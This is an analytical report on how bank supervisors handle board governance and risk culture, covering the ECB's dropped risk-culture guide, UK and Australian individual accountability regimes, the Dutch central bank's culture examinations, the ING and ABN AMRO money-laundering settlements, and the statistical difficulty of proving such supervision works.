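The ECB made boards a priority from the beginning. By 2015, it had nearly finished reviewing risk governance at all 123 banks it then supervised directly. It later reviewed more than 200 smaller banks with national authorities, and that review also found weaknesses in how boards oversee management, according to Allen & Overy's *Governance within smaller banks*.

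In early 2023, the ECB looked more closely at the boards of 20 banks. Elderson reports that many had a dominant chief executive or chair. At 11 of the 20 banks, executives routinely attended every meeting of the committees and control functions that were supposed to provide an independent view. A chief risk officer who wanted to tell such a committee that the chief executive was ignoring a problem would have had to do so in front of executives. Some of the better banks had adopted the simple fix of holding closed sessions for non-executives.

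The review also found a nomination committee whose head simply approved a new manager after a phone call from the chief executive. Elderson does not say how many banks did this.

Elderson was also worried that independent directors made up less than half of the board at around a third of all supervised banks. If he counts executives as part of the board, as his wording suggests, a fairly ordinary bank could fall above or below half. At the end of 2023, about 60% of non-executive directors at the ECB's banks were formally independent, meaning that they had no ties to the bank that might affect their judgement. A typical single board had 11 non-executives and one to three executives, so if 60% of the 11 were independent, they held between 47% and 55% of all the seats.

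The ECB reports, without giving figures, that it has often had more concerns about weak oversight at banks with very few independent directors. It also distinguishes formal independence, which supervisors can measure from a list of directors, from "independence of mind", which directors need to challenge a chief executive who is wrong.

### What the draft guide asked for

The ECB published the draft in July 2024 because it thought that banks had not made enough progress. The draft divides risk culture into four dimensions and lists "red flags" for each:

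| Dimension | What the ECB wanted | Example of a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top and leadership | The board defines the culture, discusses it regularly and sets an example | A few managers hold most of the power |
| Communication, challenge and diversity | Staff at all levels can question decisions and report mistakes | A few directors dominate the board's discussions |
| Accountability for risks | Every area of responsibility has an owner | Business units leave risk to the control functions |
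| Incentives | Pay and promotions reward prudent risk-taking | The chief risk officer's pay depends mostly on commercial targets |

The ECB warned that a red flag could have causes other than culture, so supervisors should judge each case separately.

Many of the ECB's expectations were quite specific. Banks should measure whether staff follow the culture the bank has defined. The chair should have no executive powers and preferably be independent. A bank should base its strategy on how much risk it is willing to take. The ECB also wanted executives' pay to depend partly on whether they fixed the problems that auditors and supervisors had found. Such a rule might have led Commonwealth Bank to fix its money-laundering controls sooner.

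The guide's legal status was less clear. In the introduction, the ECB described the guide as non-binding and said it created no new rules, but at the end it promised to use every available measure to make banks comply with the legal requirements "as interpreted in the ECB's supervisory expectations set out in this Guide". A bank's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the expectations were binding in practice.

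### Why the ECB dropped it

The consultation produced more than 1,000 comments. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026) announced on 26 June that a report on good practices would replace the draft guide in the first quarter of 2027. He cited the comments and a revision of the guidelines on internal governance by the European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU supervisors. The decision was part of a clean-up of about 130 ECB publications, around 40 of which will be removed.

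The change of format matters because the ECB uses a guide to tell banks what it expects them to do, and a report to describe arrangements that have worked elsewhere. A bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of these arrangements, provided it has other practices that suit it better.

PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) argues that the ECB's guides and letters had piled up over a decade and may have worked as "quasi-rules" that no legislator had passed. For example, some countries allow a bank's chair to have executive powers, but in the draft guide the ECB recommended that banks with such a chair review the arrangement. A bank could therefore obey its national law and still have to defend itself to its supervisors. The problem is worse for a group with subsidiaries in several countries. Many banks would recognise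 this case, though PwC also sells them advice on the subject. Some critics went further and argued that the ECB was exceeding its mandate by supervising culture at all.

Elderson accepted much of the narrower complaint. He wrote that a departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". Supervisors should start from the risk at each bank and explain how their concern relates to the law. The ECB plans to train most supervisory staff to use guides this way, which suggests that some teams had been treating them as checklists.

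Publishing fewer expectations also has disadvantages for banks, because they have less idea what supervisors will object to, and two joint teams may judge the same arrangement differently. Elderson points out that the ECB had often issued its guidance because banks asked for it. Dutch bankers wanted DNB to be more explicit, which is the opposite of the complaint PwC Legal describes. PwC Legal expects banks to gain flexibility but to have to explain their choices better, because calling guidance "non-binding" will not answer a concern about risk.

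A report can influence banks even when it isn't binding. In February 2026, the ECB (2026) published figures on how much time non-executive directors devote to their work, and stressed that the figures set no requirements or expectations. It added that supervisors could use them to target banks that differed materially from the others, so a bank whose directors work unusually few hours has reason to prepare an explanation.

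Until the new report appears, the ECB's 2016 statement on governance and risk appetite remains in place. It has no dedicated section on risk culture.

### What the ECB says has not changed

Elderson insists that the ECB is not lowering its standards and remains as committed to sound risk culture as before. The legal duty to review culture remains, and the joint teams can still interview directors, observe boards and order banks to fix problems without a guide. But the ECB explained in December 2025 that it had been taking fewer supervisory measures overall and concentrating on the most important risks. A minor finding about culture may therefore be less likely to lead to a formal demand, even if the standard is the same.

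Elderson also calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" that a bank is heading for trouble. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the ECB gives 73% of banks a 3 for governance, and a score that common can't identify the few that are about to fail. The specific problems behind the score, such as a chief executive whom nobody contradicts, may be better warning signs, but the ECB would need to show that banks with those problems later did worse.

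### Penalties that grow by the day

If a bank still does not fix a weakness, the ECB can set a binding requirement with a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, the ECB can impose periodic penalty payments, which accrue for each day the bank does not comply. In 2023, Elderson threatened banks with these payments if they failed to correct serious problems with their boards.

The ECB does not appear to have imposed one for a failure of governance or risk culture. Its penalties on two other banks were both about climate risk:

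| Bank | Missed requirement | Days late | Total penalty | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABANCA | Assess how much climate and environmental risks matter to the bank | 65 | €187,650 | about €2,900 |
| Crédit Agricole | The same | 75 | €7,551,050 | about €100,700 |

The ABANCA figures come from Finadium's *ECB fines Abanca €187.7k for climate risk compliance breach*. Jones Day's *ECB climate-related enforcement* dates the ECB's first disclosed climate penalty to November 2025. The ECB (2026) announced the Crédit Agricole penalty in February 2026. The amounts differ so much partly because the ECB considers a bank's daily turnover as well as the seriousness and length of the breach, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. Crédit Agricole said it did not understand why it received a "purely administrative penalty".

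The ECB can also fine a bank for a past breach. It fined J.P. Morgan €12.18 million for misreporting the figures behind its capital requirements (GRC Report, *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan €12.18 Million After Years of Capital Misreporting*). The ECB criticised the internal controls that had failed to catch the errors, but the fine was for the misreporting.

The lack of a governance penalty could mean that banks meet their deadlines, or that the ECB hesitates to enforce them. EU auditors previously found that the ECB had not escalated enough when banks had persistent weaknesses in managing credit risk, as Investment Officer reports, and credit risk is much easier to measure than culture.

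A daily penalty also requires the supervisor to identify the day on which the bank began to comply. That is easy enough for a missing risk assessment and would be possible for a vacant board seat or an overdue succession plan, but it would be very difficult for a board whose members are afraid to contradict the chief executive.

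## What do rules on individual accountability add?

The ECB's penalties and APRA's capital add-ons cost a bank's shareholders money, but the executives who let the problem grow may lose nothing. Accountability rules hold named executives and directors responsible for particular parts of the firm and put their own pay and careers at risk.

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes a parliamentary commission's view that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance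 or hiding behind collective decisions.

### How the British and Australian rules work

The British rules treat three groups of staff differently:

| Group | Who vets them | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior managers**, such as the chief executive, the head of finance and the chairs of the main board committees | The firm, then the regulators before the appointment | Their own conduct and their area of the firm |
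| **Certified staff**, whose jobs could seriously harm the firm or its customers | The firm, on appointment and every year | Their own conduct |
| **Most other staff** | The firm, through ordinary hiring | Their own conduct |

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they answer for. The firm combines these statements in a map of its management, so a supervisor can see who is in charge of what. The firm must assign certain responsibilities to senior managers, including outsourcing, whistleblowing and the adoption of the firm's culture. In practice, the manager responsible for culture answers for the effort to have it adopted, since nobody can create a culture alone.

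Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their area and keep it within the rules. The regulators can fine a manager who breaches this duty or ban them from the industry. They can't punish a manager only because something went wrong, since that can happen even when the manager has taken reasonable steps.

Pay rules that predate the regime also put pressure on senior managers. Banks must defer part of a senior manager's bonus, and can cancel the deferred part or reclaim money already paid. When a senior manager changes jobs, the new employer must also ask for references covering the previous six years.

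Australia first applied individual accountability rules to its largest banks in 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced those rules in March 2024 and expanded to insurers and pension funds a year later. Accountable persons under the regime must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws and anything that would badly damage the firm's soundness. Firms must defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for four years, unless the amount is small.

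Australian firms register their accountable persons, but Australian regulators, unlike British ones, don't assess each candidate first. An Australian executive who fails in their duties as an accountable person mainly risks disqualification and lost pay, while the large fines are for firms. For example, the penalty over Bendigo's 2023 cyber attack was imposed on the bank.

### Who would have answered for Commonwealth Bank's failure?

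Australia had no such rules when Commonwealth Bank's money-laundering controls failed. Suppose the British ones had applied.

The regulator would start with the statements of responsibilities. At the real bank, nobody was responsible for anti-money-laundering processes. British rules require a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its defences against financial crime, so the regulator would have at least one name. Other people might have to answer too:

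| Person | What they would answer for | What the regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of financial crime controls | Controls that auditors graded "Red" three times | Did they press for money, staff and an owner for each problem? |
| Head of a large business unit | The controls in that unit | Was it enough to tell the central risk function? |
| Chair of the audit committee | The committee's oversight of audit findings | Should they have asked for the full reports and questioned the executives? |
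| Junior compliance officer | Their own work | Did they act honestly and carefully? |

To penalise one of the first three for failing in their area, the regulator would have to prove that the bank broke a rule, that the person was responsible for the activity in question, and that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The bank's breaches would establish the first point and the statement of responsibilities the second, so most of the argument would be about the third.

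The PRA considers the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager delegated sensibly and monitored the result. *PS12/26* (2026), a policy statement on recent changes to the regime, notes that the PRA also considers how long the person had been in the job and how soon they could have acted. An executive who took over a month before the second Red report in 2015 would have a good defence. One who had been in charge since 2013 would have to explain why the bank closed four of the five original issues without fully addressing the risks. An old email asking for more staff would help, but not much if the executive accepted a refusal and did nothing for two years.

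Under the British rules, executives would be less able to avoid consequences by leaving their bank. The executives responsible for Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines had left by the time it considered whose pay to cut. The British rules would still have let the bank cancel their deferred bonuses, and would have required a new employer in British finance to ask about their conduct.

The rules would probably have solved the problem of the missing owner. They would have done less about complacency, because a named executive can be as convinced as everyone else that the bank is well run. But the threat of a personal penalty would at least have given that executive a reason to check while profits were high.

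### What the PRA's evaluation found

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and individual senior managers. It also surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and reviewed regulatory data. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of supervisors found it helped them hold individuals to account.

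Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the survey covered less than 10% of the PRA's 1,500 firms, but 120 or so firms, if well chosen, are enough to give a fair idea of industry opinion. A bigger problem, which the PRA acknowledged, is that the regulator was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked. Reid's interviewees all asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. An earlier FCA review also relied heavily on interviews, with 45 people at 15 firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019).

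The PRA also cites a survey in which the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees were judging their leaders rather than themselves. But the group of employees surveyed changed over the period, and there is no comparison with banks outside the regime.

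The records of what firms did are less encouraging. A firm must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules with a written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 104 such notifications about certified staff and 16 about senior managers. Senior managers held about 7,850 posts, so the PRA received roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 of those posts.

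Firms were more willing to cut pay. Between 2014 and 2018, they reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to reduce someone's bonus. The two figures suggest that firms prefer to deal with failures through pay, which does less damage to someone's record. They don't prove that firms hid misconduct, because they cover different periods and a firm can cut a bonus without finding that anyone broke a conduct rule. The PRA could not show that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

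None of this measures whether banks took fewer risks. An econometric study could test that by comparing firms that had come under the rules with similar firms that had not, before and after the change. Britain's timetable makes some comparison possible, since the full regime reached banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. Comparing banks with insurers would be imperfect, because senior people at insurers were already under similar rules between 2016 and 2018, and insurers take different risks from banks.

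### Few penalties, but a name in every letter

Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and 16 of these investigations were still under way at the end of that period. The cases it had finished mostly concerned breaches of older standards, because investigations take years. In 2023, it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed a key supplier properly before a 2018 computer migration that left customers unable to use their accounts. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

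With so few cases, an executive might conclude that the personal risk is small. The PRA says it relies mainly on day-to-day supervision. When it writes to a firm about an important weakness, it increasingly asks which senior manager is responsible for fixing it. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, promised in 2018 to ask who was "on the hook" for each priority and how success or failure would affect their pay. Similarly, ANZ's undertaking to APRA makes named executives answerable for the repair plan.

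Making a named executive responsible for fixing a problem may be the regime's most useful contribution to culture supervision. If an examiner tells a board that it avoids bad news, and the whole board is responsible for changing that, each director can wait for someone else to start. A named executive has to report back. The board still has to cooperate, since one executive can't make the others listen.

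Vetting also has an effect that can't be seen from penalties. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed only about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected anyone. Some firms will have withdrawn candidates who were about to fail, and others will have changed their plans.

### Britain loosens its rules

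In July 2025, the British government and both regulators began consulting on reforms to halve the regime's burden on firms. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. A stand-in could already fill an unexpected vacancy for 12 weeks without approval, but the regulators had to decide whether to approve a successor within that time. Now the firm only has to submit the application within the 12 weeks, and the stand-in must follow the senior managers' conduct rules. The PRA has also cut its median time for deciding on senior manager applications from 62 days to 28.

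The larger changes need a new law. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government plans to take the certification of staff below senior managers out of legislation and let the regulators write lighter rules. It also intends to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave those to the regulators too. Firms with many certified staff complained of having to carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality.

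The regulators published their own proposals on 22 October. The proposals would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA expects the package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of their compliance costs under the regime, after one-off costs of £61.7 million. Firms would still have to check that staff are suitable. For some senior posts, they would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of asking for approval, but the duties of those posts would stay the same. The FCA proposes to introduce the changes in the second half of 2027, if Parliament passes the law.

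The case for dropping the yearly certificate is fairly strong, since neither the government nor the PRA has shown that it improves conduct. But much of the evidence against it comes from firms that pay for it. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 89% of firms thought certification covered the right people. Five years later, when the government asked whether to remove it from the law, a large majority of respondents said yes. A firm could honestly give both answers, but how much support certification appears to have depends heavily on the question asked.

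Replacing approval with notification is riskier. The FCA concedes that the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Some respondents told HM Treasury that a firm might appoint an unsuitable person under pressure from its group's headquarters. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* have a similar worry. Under the present system, a regulator can raise doubts before the person starts and let the firm withdraw the application quietly, which is easier than removing someone already in the job.

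### The EU adds statements while Australia cuts forms

The European Union is moving towards the British model. Under a revised banking directive, banks must write a statement of roles, duties and reporting lines for every board member, senior manager and head of a key function such as risk or compliance. The statements help supervisors judge whether these people are suitable. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to put this requirement into national law, according to Deloitte's *Fixing the foundations*.

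Deloitte, which advises banks on such projects, found that writing these statements in Britain could lead to difficult conversations about accountability and pay. Those conversations are useful because two executives may discover that each thought the other was in charge. But a statement only records who has a duty, and other rules determine whether a regulator can penalise that person for neglecting it.

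APRA has used its accountability regime as a reason to cut paperwork elsewhere. Its draft governance standard of June 2026 merged five standards and proposed ending routine fit and proper forms for about 6,000 people, as RegTech Analyst's *APRA's governance overhaul targets poor oversight culture* reports. But the draft also strengthened the requirements for directors and executives to be fit and proper. Firms would have to check that these people meet the requirements, with less routine reporting to APRA.

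### Did Dutch bankers change because they feared for their jobs?

In the Netherlands, the personal pressure may have come from the fit and proper test, which DNB keeps formally separate from its culture examinations. Many bankers did not believe the two were separate. One told Conley and colleagues that every meeting with DNB was part of their fit and proper evaluation.

DNB's staff consistently denied a direct link, though some admitted that concerns about a person could reach other supervisors through routine information sharing. One examiner said that a culture finding could in theory lead DNB to reassess a board member, but that this had never happened. DNB's culture work did result in dismissals, but a board member can leave without a formal reassessment. Conley and colleagues heard of a chief executive whom DNB persuaded to leave and who later thanked DNB, having already realised that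 the job was a bad fit.

One lawyer who had advised many boards had seen supervisory boards begin to ask management tougher questions and take more responsibility for culture. The lawyer gave the programme credit for this but thought very little of it would have happened if bankers had not feared, perhaps mistakenly, for their fit and proper status.

This is one lawyer's opinion, and lawyers may be inclined to think that people change only when they face a sanction. One banker disliked hearing the examiners' remarks about their leadership style but found them useful. Still, the lawyer's explanation is plausible, because losing the right to sit on any bank's board threatens a director far more than an awkward report does. DNB could test it by checking whether boards acted faster on culture findings when several members were due for reassessment.

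If the lawyer is right, another regulator that copied the Dutch interviews and surveys without also having power over people's careers could get much weaker results. A regulator with that power would have to decide how openly to link its culture findings to its decisions about individuals. A secret link would be unfair to the people being examined, because they could not contest the evidence. If bankers believe in a link that doesn't exist, the regulator benefits from a fear that it officially says is unfounded, and the benefit may fade once they notice that nobody fails the test because of a culture finding.

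### Candour or a paper trail?

Fear for their careers can also make directors less candid with culture examiners, who need honest remarks as evidence. An adviser told Conley and colleagues that clients postponed sensitive topics when a DNB observer was in the room.

Personal liability has a similar effect on what managers write down. A manager who may have to prove years later that they took reasonable steps has good reason to keep records. Some of these records are valuable. For example, firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff, and a new manager who receives a written list of unresolved problems can hardly claim not to have known about them. Other records mainly protect the author, as when a manager sends colleagues a warning, files a copy and does nothing more about the problem.

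Liability can encourage candour too. Before the regime, a senior banker was often safer not knowing about a problem. Now ignorance is a poor defence if a reasonable manager would have asked, so executives have a reason to look for bad news. Staying silent is also risky, because they must tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

The effect on junior staff is less certain. A warning from them can make their boss liable, so a nervous boss may welcome it or may prefer to hear it off the record. The PRA found that early anxiety about the regime had faded by 2020. But firms were still nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, and employees were sensitive about such comments. Someone who expects one admitted mistake to appear in their references for six years has a reason to keep quiet about it.

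Much therefore depends on how regulators treat people who report their own problems. Regulators can be lenient under the reasonable steps test, because reporting a problem early and asking for help is often what a reasonable manager would do. If they publish cases in which early reporting protected a manager, others will have more reason to speak up. Culture examiners could also promise not to pass on what people say in interviews except in cases of serious misconduct, and leave the question of blame to a separate team that collects its own evidence. This would remove some of the pressure that the Dutch lawyer thought so important, but the examiners would probably hear more of the truth.

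## Did culture supervision change how banks behave?

Culture supervision seems to have changed how some boards discuss their own behaviour, but nobody has shown that it reduced misconduct or made banks safer. The evidence is mostly interviews, DNB's accounts of its own work and a few Australian cases. Two of the largest Dutch banks broke anti-money-laundering law for years while DNB's programme was running.

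### What bankers and their advisers noticed

Conley and colleagues carried out the most detailed outside study. They invited a wide range of people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, which they call an "opportunity sample". They believe these included every DNB employee who had helped plan or run the programme up to early 2017. In interviews averaging about an hour, they asked people about their experiences of the supervision, how effective they thought it was and how DNB could improve it. The researchers did not measure outcomes such as losses or rule breaches, or set out to judge whether the programme worked. They concluded that people had responded fairly well to it but that its tangible effect "remains unproven".

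Opinions on the effect of DNB's culture programme varied widely. One banker saw no effect because DNB had told the bank its culture was fine. Another banker, asked whether they could imagine a culture programme that worked, said "No". One outside adviser had seen the culture change at several banks and credited DNB. A second adviser saw no evidence yet that the programme was working. This adviser had noticed a change in two boardrooms, but thought the banks might have been more worried about public opinion than about DNB.

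The researchers also heard about two boards that had resisted DNB's findings. At one, a member was openly angry, but two years later the board had made the proposed changes. When DNB returned to the other, it found little change and lasting resentment. The first case succeeded in that the board did what DNB wanted, but it doesn't show whether the bank then managed its risks better.

The study might have found a larger or smaller effect if the bankers who refused had taken part. Conley and colleagues suggest that some may have had an unpleasant experience, in which DNB found problems, demanded changes and came back to check. If so, the study may have missed the banks where the programme had the most effect. But others may have considered the exercise a waste of time.

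It is also unclear how much would have changed without DNB. Several bankers said they would have taken culture seriously anyway because of the financial crisis and public distrust of banks. Some advisers worried that boards would wait for DNB to tell them what to do instead of thinking for themselves. The bankers did not see this happening, but few executives would admit to it if it were.

The independent evaluation that DNB cites adds little evidence on whether banks changed their behaviour. According to the evaluation, the method is "original and effective", but none of the conclusions that DNB lists in its handbook compares banks before and after an examination.

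### What DNB says it achieved

DNB claimed success early. Scholten (2015), in *Governance, Behavior & Culture*, a presentation by one of DNB's psychologists, stated that five years of experience had shown that supervisors could effectively reduce these risks. The examples were changes in how boards worked, such as appointing a devil's advocate or strengthening the role of independent directors. DNB's handbook from the same year has a similar list. Some of the improvements on it look less secure in DNB's 2023 review of 19 banks:

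| | Improvements DNB reported in 2015 | Problems DNB reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict at the top** | Supervisory boards stepped in when a management board worked badly together | Supervisory boards tended to step in too late, and then replaced one or two people |
| **Control functions** | Boards involved them more and earlier | About half of the banks did not involve them enough |
| **Culture change** | Firms paid more attention to carrying out changes than to making plans | Banks often planned every detail from the top and left little room to learn |

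This doesn't mean the banks got worse. The 2015 list describes changes DNB had seen at some firms, including insurers and pension funds. The 2023 review covers only banks, nearly half of them foreign, and DNB had examined most of them because it was already worried about them. Banks chosen that way will have more problems than average.

For the same reason, it is hard to verify DNB's main conclusion in 2023, which was that banks had made "tangible improvements" since 2010–2015. DNB gives rough shares for many of its findings:

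| Finding in the 2023 review | Share of the 19 banks |
|---|---|
| The bank had deliberately tried to improve its decision-making | The majority |
| Employees saw senior managers as role models | About half |
| Senior managers worked actively on their group dynamics | Slightly less than half |
| Senior managers did not reflect regularly enough | Half |
| The bank had too positive a view of its own risk culture | Half |
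| Members of the top team felt little connection to each other | Over half |
| The top team had difficulty handling conflict | Almost a third |

DNB published no comparable figures for the earlier period, so we cannot tell whether "about half" is an improvement. The closest earlier figure is from the 2015 handbook, in which DNB reported serious problems with board culture at more than half of the boards it had assessed. That figure uses a different measure and covers a different set of firms.

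Part of the review covers two banks that DNB examined several times. At first, people at both banks blamed outside causes for their problems, rushed to fix symptoms and seldom reflected on their own behaviour. DNB advised senior managers to set a better example, encourage feedback and look for root causes. Both banks later worked to make it safer to speak up. Bank A held sessions on how its boards had contributed to problems, and Bank B began to examine causes before acting.

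Both banks also kept some old habits. People at Bank A were under pressure from targets and a heavy workload, and still tended to act before they understood a problem. They also felt misunderstood by the supervisor. Bank B continued to plan change as if it were a construction project, and frustrations grew because people rarely discussed how they worked together.

These cases at least compare each bank with its own past. But DNB chose which two to describe, gave the advice and judged the results. It also examined both banks because it was concerned about them, and a bank examined at a bad moment will often look better later. For example, a board that is feuding when the examiners arrive may have stopped by their next visit, whatever they recommended.

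DNB deserves some credit for reporting so many persistent problems in a programme it runs itself. Its examples of good behaviour are more debatable. At one bank with large backlogs of files, the chief risk officer came in at weekends to help clear them, and employees appreciated the support. This may have been good leadership, but it may also be a sign that the bank had too few staff, and understaffing was central to the two big Dutch money-laundering cases.

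### ING and ABN AMRO

ING and ABN AMRO both settled criminal cases for failing to check customers and report suspicious transactions. The figures below come from the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018) and the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021):

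| | ING | ABN AMRO |
|---|---|---|
| Date of settlement | 4 September 2018 | 19 April 2021 |
| Years of misconduct | 2010–2016 | 2014–2020 |
| Fine | €675 million | €300 million |
| Repayment of unlawful gains | €100 million | €180 million |
| Total | €775 million | €480 million |

The unlawful gains were the money each bank saved by spending too little on compliance staff. DNB began supervising culture in 2010 or 2011, so both banks were breaking the law while the programme was running, and ABN AMRO continued for about a decade after it began.

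According to *Investigation Houston*, the prosecutors' statement of facts on ING, the shortage of staff led the bank to limit the number of alerts from its system for detecting suspicious transactions largely to what staff could handle. For several types of warning sign, the system stopped after three alerts a day. It also ranked transactions by how unusual they were relative to the account's normal activity, so a €10,000 payment on an account that normally handled €100 came above a €99 million payment on an account that normally handled €1 million. Between 2010 and 2013, the system produced 49 alerts about one company, and staff dismissed all of them with almost no further investigation.

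The prosecutors attributed much of this to culture. In some decisions, ING had put commercial goals ahead of compliance. Each of the three lines concentrated on its own role, and none took responsibility for the whole process. Employees knew about serious shortcomings, but senior managers hardly ever heard about them. When DNB warned senior managers, they passed the warnings down without properly checking what happened next.

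At ABN AMRO, the system produced more alerts than staff could handle, creating a backlog that lasted for years. The bank also put about 5.5 million retail customers in its lowest risk category after an automated check of their identity data, without adequately analysing the risks. DNB had given repeated warnings, as had the bank's own compliance and audit departments and its supervisory board. Prosecutors attributed the offences to the organisation as a whole. ABN AMRO reported that prosecutors later dismissed the cases against four former directors.

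DNB does not name the banks whose culture it examines, but according to its handbook, the large banks were among those it had assessed by 2015, so it had probably examined both. If so, the examiners may have missed the problem because they concentrated on boards, while many of the people who knew about the shortcomings at ING worked much further down. Or the examiners may have found the problem and failed to persuade the bank to change. These explanations call for different improvements to the method, but outsiders can't tell which is right because DNB's reports to boards are confidential.

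The programme may have helped despite the scandals, because the misconduct might have been worse or lasted longer without it. ING's problems also began before DNB's first culture examination. In 2011, the bank had to start repairing its files on more than a million customers who had joined before 2007. Commonwealth Bank had very similar failures in Australia, where no regulator sent psychologists into boardrooms. Still, a method meant to catch problems early should have had a good chance of detecting that bad news was not reaching ING's senior managers.

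ABN AMRO provides a further test, because the repair plan it carried out under DNB's supervision included changing its governance and culture. In July 2026, DNB fined the bank €8.5 million for serious shortcomings between September 2023 and September 2024 (DNB, 2026). ABN AMRO had again monitored some high-risk customers badly. It relied heavily on their explanations without properly checking them, and often closed investigations even when essential information was missing. The new failures cover one year and only some of the high-risk customers, so the bank may well have improved since 2020. But at least two years after the settlement, the bank still showed an attitude that the culture work should have changed.

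### What the Australian cases can support

Commonwealth Bank is the best example of lasting change, since Promontory found in 2026 that its improvements were still in place. But APRA's inquiry and capital add-on were only part of the pressure on the bank in 2018, and the board would have had good reasons to change without them. The royal commission was questioning bankers in public that year, and the bank agreed to pay A$700 million to settle AUSTRAC's court case over money laundering. That penalty is at least seven times the estimated yearly cost of an A$1 billion add-on.

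Comparing the major banks doesn't separate these influences, because all four faced the public pressure of the royal commission and APRA imposed add-ons on all four.

The Australian record supports the more modest conclusion that a large bank under strong pressure from several directions can improve how it handles non-financial risk and keep the improvements for years. This matters because some bankers doubt that outsiders can change a bank's culture at all. But the record doesn't show whether examining culture adds anything to the effect of fines, publicity and ordinary demands to fix broken controls.

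### Does banking culture make people less honest?

Culture supervision can reduce misconduct only if culture influences misconduct. Alain Cohn and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a 2014 *Nature* experiment, which Conley and colleagues summarise, with 128 employees of a large international bank who had an average of 11.5 years' experience.

Each person tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. They knew in advance whether heads or tails would win, and each winning toss could earn them $20. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but an honest group should report about 50% winning tosses.

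Before the tosses, one group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank they worked at and what their position was. The other group answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched:

| | Winning tosses reported | Estimated share of losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reminded of their job | 58.2% | 16% |
| Not reminded | 51.6% | 3% |

The last column assumes that half of all tosses lose. The group that reported 8.2 percentage points too many wins therefore misreported about 8.2 of every 50 losing tosses, or 16%. The 3% in the other group is small enough to be luck. Employees in the bank's core business cheated more than those in support functions. The researchers found no similar effect among people from other industries, including manufacturing, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals.

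The evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would typically produce a difference of 2.8 percentage points, and the actual difference was 6.6. The cause is also uncertain. Thinking about their job may have reminded these people of the bank's norms, which a regulator could try to change, or it may just have made them think about money, which any banking job will do.

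In a 2019 follow-up, *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with employees of other banks and did not find that reminding them of their job made them cheat more. This weakens the case for a general "banker effect". The original result may have been a fluke, or banks may differ in how honest their employees are, which would give culture examiners a reason to compare them. Banks that let researchers test their employees' honesty may also be more honest than those that refuse.

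Supervisors most need a study that measures the culture of several banks and then tracks which of them break the law, and neither experiment did this. Lying about a coin toss for $20 is also quite different from ignoring suspicious customers for seven years. In the bank's case, most of those involved gained little personally, and many knew only a small part of the problem.

### Why it is so hard to prove an effect

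Serious misconduct is rare and there are few large banks, so even an excellent programme could look useless. If 10% of banks commit serious misconduct in a typical year and culture supervision cuts this to 5%, 20 supervised banks would average one case a year and 20 others would average two. In any single year, there would still be about a 39% chance that the supervised group had at least as many cases as the other group.

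A researcher can calculate how much data would be enough. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the two yearly rates are p₁ and p₂, and their average is p, each group needs this many observations:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives about 435 bank-years in each group, where one bank-year is one bank observed for one year. With 20 banks in each group, the study would take about 22 years. Other assumptions give very different results:

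| Yearly rate without supervision | Yearly rate with supervision | Bank-years needed in each group | Years with 20 banks in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,213 | 161 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 | 22 |
| 10% | 2% | 138 | 7 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 | 4 |

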